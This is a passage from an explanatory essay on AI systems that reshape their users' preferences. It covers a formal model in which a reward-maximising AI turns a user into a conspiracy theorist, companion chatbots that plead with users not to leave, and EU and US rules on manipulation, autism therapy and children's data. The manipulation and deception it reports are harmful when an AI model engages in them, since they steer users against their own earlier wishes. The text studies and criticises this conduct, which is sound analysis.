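Later approval still counts for something. Children who resist learning to read are usually glad as adults that they learned, and we don't suspect their teachers of brainwashing. Reading also equips them to disagree with their teachers, whereas Maya's new tastes leave her with fewer friends who might tell her something is wrong.

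### Rules for software that can change its user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Standard models treat a person's reward function, which is their way of scoring events, as fixed. In this model it can change, including as a result of the software's actions.

In their simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He currently scores being shown them at −100, but would score it at +100 once converted. Showing them at every step totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, while doing nothing totals 0. Software that picks the highest total over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

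The arithmetic alone can't show what is wrong with this. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a different story in which the influence looks good. For example, a music teacher might put up with a pupil's early misery because the pupil will come to love the violin.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. Applied to Maya, each has a weakness:

| Rule | What it gets wrong |
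|---|---|
| Score each moment by her preferences at that moment | The software gains by making her easier to please early on |
| Score everything by her final preferences | Any method of winning her over counts as a success |
| Score everything by her starting preferences | She can't change her mind, even for good reasons |
| Score by the preferences she would have had without the software | It can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still push her away from them |
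| Forbid any change to how her preferences would have developed | There may be almost nothing left for the software to do |
| Look only one step ahead | Some manipulation pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Choose one set of preferences as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change her |
| Act only if no possible version of her would prefer that the software did nothing | One dissenting version can block a change that most people would welcome |

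Software that follows the third rule can also make a person miserable by acting on his own wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The software would act on his starting wish by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though Derek, once a poet, would score every further step at −10.

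The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the safest. If the plain goodbye counts as doing nothing, the rule blocks the pleading, because Maya's earlier preferences give the pleading a score of 34 and the plain goodbye 52. But the rule could also block the planned HeartSteps app, which is meant to change how people feel about physical activity. A man may want to become someone who enjoys walking, even though he currently prefers the sofa. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about one's own preferences. This is a serious gap, because an adult's informed request to be changed is one of the best reasons for changing him.

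Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and propose five limits on how it does so:

- **Inner coherence.** The software shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values. But it could also end the conflict by wearing down the values, as when Maya stops caring about her friends.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of what happened when she looks back. Kanwal and Tran judge this by her preferences at the end, so the pleading passes, 51 to 36.
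- **Bounded influence.** The software may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with some baseline. This measures the size of a change and not its direction, so it limits a good teacher as much as a manipulator.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The software shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. This rules out false claims of suffering, but a chatbot that says it has "one more thing" to tell her may be telling the truth.
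- **Empowerment.** When the software is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. But people sometimes want fewer options. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

The limits work better together, since a rule against false claims and a cap on the speed of change would each stop some tactics the other allows. But Kanwal and Tran do not say how large the caps should be. They also concede that comparing a person with how she would have developed without any intervention does not work if she was already addicted, because not intervening would then leave the addiction in place.

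Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, is more optimistic and thinks companies can manage manipulation by tailoring a chatbot to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. The chatbot would track changes in what a user wants partly through engagement, and the main difficulty would be separating stable preferences from passing noise. Maya's six evenings a week would look like a very stable preference. The company would need data showing that the pleading had caused it, and engagement figures for Maya alone can't show that.

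*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also focuses on the cause of a change. It argues that an AI system should follow a legitimate change in someone's moral views but might ignore an illegitimate one. This seems right, but it requires knowing how the change came about. Sharma and colleagues face the same difficulty when they look for chatbot replies that alter a user's moral judgements in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". Maya, for example, could claim that either set of values is authentic.

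A company could get better evidence by asking Maya before she signs up whether she wants an app that may come to matter more to her than her friends, and asking her again after a month away from it. If she approves both times, her answers count for much more than a rating given in the middle of a chat, though some changes outlast a month's absence. The company could also give plain goodbyes to a random group of users and see whether their friendships change differently from other users'.

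### Manipulation without harm, and harm without manipulation

Suppose a walking app tells a man that his friend Tom walked 9,000 steps yesterday, when Tom really walked 3,000. The man goes out to catch up, keeps walking for a year, loses weight and feels better. The app has manipulated him, but it is hard to find any harm unless the lie itself counts as one.

Susser and colleagues would say that manipulation damages a person's autonomy (the ability to govern one's own life) even when it does no other harm. Klenk and Jeff Hancock disagree. They argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that online manipulation reduces autonomy has to show it with evidence. The people who told Jessie again that they were leaving, and then left, are evidence for this view. Jessie had manipulated them into chatting for another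 minute, but they still knew what they wanted and did it. The argument is less reassuring for Chen and Hiniker's participants, some of whom felt responsible for a companion's feelings for months.

Harm without manipulation is at least as common. An honest walking coach can set a goal that its user happily accepts but that injures his knee. A therapist can fully explain an eye-contact programme to the parents, use only praise and toys as rewards, sincerely believe that it will help, and still leave a child exhausted every afternoon. A regulator that banned only manipulation would allow this programme to continue, and one that acted only on evidence of harm would miss the app that lied about Tom.

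## What do laws and professional rules allow?

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems because of how they influence people, but only if they are likely to cause significant harm. These bans probably would not cover the walking app that lied about Tom's step count or the honest eye-contact programme that exhausts a child.

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. National authorities can fine a company that breaks them up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

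### Harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies to a system that a company sells or uses in the EU if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
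- That decision causes significant harm to the person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the European Commission explains how it interprets each condition. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

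Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings from people. The small model that learned to encourage gullible users' harmful plans is an example. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The ban does cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a chatbot's open plea not to leave could count.

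Regulators normally decide whether a system distorts behaviour by asking how it would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test that comes from consumer law. They can also look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. Looking at individuals matters for software that manipulates 2% of its users and gives nearly everyone else sensible advice, because an average user would notice nothing wrong.

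Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't qualify. The guidelines give a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, as an example of significant psychological harm. They also describe a permitted companion app with a human-like design that keeps users more engaged without causing unhealthy attachment. The two apps could look identical to a new user. A regulator needs evidence of what happens to people over months to tell them apart, and the company holds most of that evidence.

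The Commission is surprisingly lenient about subliminal techniques that serve a good purpose. In another of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses them to get people to stop smoking, which the Commission considers legal because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Many smokers would agree, but defenders of unpleasant therapies have long made the same argument, and in both cases someone other than the patient weighs the benefits against the discomfort. The Commission has a better reason for allowing subliminal techniques in a language-learning system, where users know about them and have freely agreed, but its smoking example doesn't mention agreement.

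### Exploiting age or disability

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired an informed decision, because a young child may be unable to make one. The regulator must still show that the system distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness isn't listed, so a lonely adult with a companion app has to rely on the ban on manipulation.

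Two of the Commission's examples use techniques familiar to behaviour analysts. In the first, an AI toy uses shaping by giving a child digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. In the second, a game uses a variable schedule of reinforcement, studying each child's behaviour and giving unpredictable rewards to keep them playing. The Commission adds that ordinary toys, games and learning apps are legal.

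This ban is much harder to apply to therapy. Suppose a robot praises an autistic boy whenever he looks at its face. The robot is certainly designed to change his behaviour, but his parents might call the change an improvement while a self-advocate might call it a distortion. The guidelines don't settle which of them is right. A regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely, and researchers have collected little evidence on how likely any autism therapy is to cause such harm.

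### What the Act allows as medical treatment

A further obstacle is the European Commission's *Recital 29*, a paragraph from the Act's preamble that guides judges in reading the law but doesn't create rules of its own. According to the recital, the bans shouldn't affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation. Autism isn't a mental disease, but "such as" leaves the list open, so a clinic could plausibly argue that its therapy is covered.

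The treatment must be lawful and medically sound, and the recital gives the example of "explicit consent of the individuals or their legal representatives". Since consent is only an example, a parent's signature can't excuse a treatment that breaks other standards. But the word "or" allows a representative to consent instead of the patient, and the recital neither requires nor mentions the patient's own assent. The guidelines are slightly stricter because they make consent a condition of using subliminal techniques in treatment, but they also accept it from either the patient or a representative.

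Kirk Murphy's treatment could have met this standard in 1970, since his parents agreed to it and few professionals objected. A clinic offering the same treatment with AI today would have trouble meeting the standard mainly because medical opinion has changed, so the recital protects patients only as well as current medical standards do.

*Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion EU AI Act*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that companies may claim a "therapeutic" purpose in their terms of service to justify manipulation. A regulator could ask these companies which medical standards their apps follow. Most mental-health apps have never been clinically tested, so many companies would struggle to answer.

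Amendments to the Act in 2026 left both bans unchanged. They added prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). They also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet extra safety requirements. Those rules will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products (Council of the EU, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

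### The UN disability convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives much less support to proxy consent. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to give them the support they need to exercise it. Article 17 gives them a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity, but doesn't define what would violate it.

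In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. If a serious effort fails to establish what an adult wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of his will and preferences rather than his best interests. On this view, Daniel's mother couldn't approve 20 hours of therapy a week simply because she thought it would be good for him. She would need evidence from his conduct that he would accept it.

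When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they stated that it permits substitute decisions in some circumstances. The committee's approach works well for an adult like Daniel, who shows what he likes. It is less helpful for someone who gives no clear sign of what they want, because a relative who tries to interpret that person's will may only be giving her own opinion of the person's interests.

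The convention makes a child's best interests a primary consideration. It also gives disabled children the right to express their views, with help suited to their age and disability, and requires adults to give those views due weight. A parent can consent for a four-year-old, but a robot that ignores the child whenever he turns away is hard to reconcile with his right to express his views.

The EU has joined the convention, and the European Commission accepts that the AI Act must be interpreted in line with such treaties. The recital mentions only legal representatives, but a court could interpret it in line with the convention to include the child's own views. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so American courts aren't bound by it.

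### American laws on companion chatbots

American rules on companion chatbots come mainly from the states. California's law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if users might otherwise think it is, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Users can sue for damages if a violation injures them.

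The bill originally went further. As introduced on 30 January 2025, it required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging excessive engagement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)*. One analysis for the California Legislature used the behaviour analysts' term, "variable reinforcement schedule". The clause was still in the bill when it reached the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but it isn't in the law. Another analysis for the Legislature (2025) reports that the Assembly's amendments had significantly narrowed the bill. A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, had opposed the bill.

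Parts of the clause would have been hard to enforce. Warm replies come irregularly in any conversation, and a court would have needed data to show that they acted as reinforcers. The ban on encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" could also have applied to a chatbot whose answers were just useful. But a random gift for opening the app is easy to recognise, so the legislature could have banned such features and dropped the rest of the clause. Unlike the European rule about children's games, this ban would not have required proof of harm.

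MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026, but names only eleven. Oregon's and Washington's laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's goes beyond warnings and restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. The IAPP's *A view from DC* gives examples of these techniques, including building romantic bonds and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

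### Therapy laws and children's data

A few states also limit AI in therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Professionals may use AI for paperwork, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. They must also review any treatment plan that AI drafts. Nevada bars companies from offering AI that acts as a mental-health professional, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. The Illinois law covers "behavioral health", which could include ABA, although lawmakers seem to have had talking therapy in mind.

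Parents have a separate right to control their children's data. Under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, online services for children must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. A school can consent on the parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. Leila's reading tutor may have got permission to watch her through a camera this way. In the EU, when a company relies on consent to use a child's data, a parent must give that consent until the child turns 16, or a lower age, down to 13, in some countries.

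None of these rules covers what the software trains the child to do. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American law, proposed requiring companies to get a parent's consent before using a child's contact details to send notifications that draw the child back to an app. Its final rule in 2025 left that requirement out.

### Rules for behaviour analysts

Behaviour analysts with the main American certification must follow its ethics code or risk losing it. The code requires them to get informed consent, and assent "when applicable". With some exceptions, they must also try less intrusive methods before restrictive or punishing ones. Analysts have to apply the code's general duties to any software they use, although the code has no section on AI. An engineer who builds an app without a certified analyst has no duties under the code.

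Two newer documents apply these duties to AI. One is *Artificial Intelligence and Behavior Analysis* (second version, December 2025), by the Artificial Intelligence Consortium for Applied Behavior Analysis, a volunteer group. The other is *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis*, which a group led by Gainey, Olive and Womack wrote for the Council of Autism Service Providers, the trade association that recommends long hours of therapy. The consortium says it has no authority over anyone, and the council presents its guidance as information rather than professional advice.

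Both documents keep a professional in charge. The consortium holds analysts responsible for everything the software produces and wants them to treat its suggestions as a starting point. Clients and families should be able to challenge a recommendation that AI has influenced. The council wants organisations to understand how a system works before using it for tasks such as recommending a child's weekly hours of therapy. It also wants them to offer families an alternative without AI "when possible", and warns that a new version of the software may recommend different goals, so a family's original consent may no longer cover the treatment. But the human in control is the analyst. A four-year-old can't appeal against a treatment plan, and neither document's advice on consent mentions the child's assent.

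The consortium tells analysts to take measurements before they introduce an AI tool and then check whether it helps or hinders progress towards the client's goals. This is good advice for a useful goal such as learning to ask for help, but the check doesn't test the goal itself. A robot that gets a child to make eye contact faster will look like a success whether or not eye contact is a good goal. The council asks whether changes benefit the client and family, which is closer to Wolf's idea of social validity, but it also sets no limits on the goals.

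The consortium takes misuse more seriously than the council does. It warns that tools built for therapy could later be used for surveillance or punishment, or to deny services to people an organisation considers risky. A school might install a camera to detect a boy hitting his head, then take away his playtime when the camera detects him flapping his hands. The consortium expects analysts on development teams to foresee such uses and press for safeguards. Its advice is less clear about a camera designed from the start to stop the flapping.

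Neither document says much about software that rewards a client directly. They mostly cover analysts who use AI to write notes, study data or draft goals. They neither recommend nor require that a company disclose its reward function or keep a lesson from restarting after a child has tried to leave. The consortium wants the people affected to help design and evaluate AI tools, though the members it lists work mostly at universities, therapy providers and technology companies.

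### Three products

Three example systems are a robot that teaches an autistic boy to make eye contact, an app that coaches a man to walk more, and a companion chatbot for a 15-year-old girl.

| Product | EU AI Act | American law | Behaviour analysts' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy robot | Banned if it exploits his age or disability and significant harm is likely | Illinois's therapy law may apply, as may the law on children's data | Apply if a certified analyst is responsible |
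| Step-count coach | Banned if it manipulates or deceives him and significant harm is likely | General consumer law against deception | Usually don't apply |
| Teenage companion | Banned if it exploits her age and significant harm is likely | State chatbot laws apply, but the federal law on children's data doesn't | Don't apply |

The robot's legal position depends heavily on whether its makers call it therapy. The AI Act bans software that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that read the boy's expressions during an ordinary lesson could break that rule, but one that did so as part of his treatment might not. In Illinois, calling the lesson therapy could instead bring the robot under a law that forbids AI from detecting clients' emotions. Neither law requires anyone to consider whether eye contact is worth teaching. A certified analyst has to consider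 whether the goal benefits the boy, but many have decided that it does.

The walking coach faces the fewest rules. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water, which would be illegal even if the company never intended it. An honest app that sets a goal too high for a man's knee uses no forbidden technique, and the lie about Tom does no significant harm. European consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it mainly protects people's decisions as customers, and going for a walk isn't such a decision. If the company secretly gives a weight of 10 to whether he opens the app, none of these rules clearly requires it to tell him.

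The companion app faces the most rules, but they still leave large gaps. Suppose the girl chats for two hours every night. Whenever she says goodbye, the chatbot replies that it has one more thing to tell her, and she stays. California only requires the company to show a break reminder every three hours, so she may never see one. She is too old for the federal law on children's data. The European guidelines describe human-like design that fosters unhealthy attachment in children. This fits her case well, but a regulator would have to show that her attachment was likely to do her significant harm. From January, Washington's new law may restrict the chatbot's reply if the reply counts as a manipulative engagement technique.

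From July 2027, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* requires companies in California to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for suicidal users. It does not require them to report how often a chatbot kept a teenager talking after she had said goodbye.
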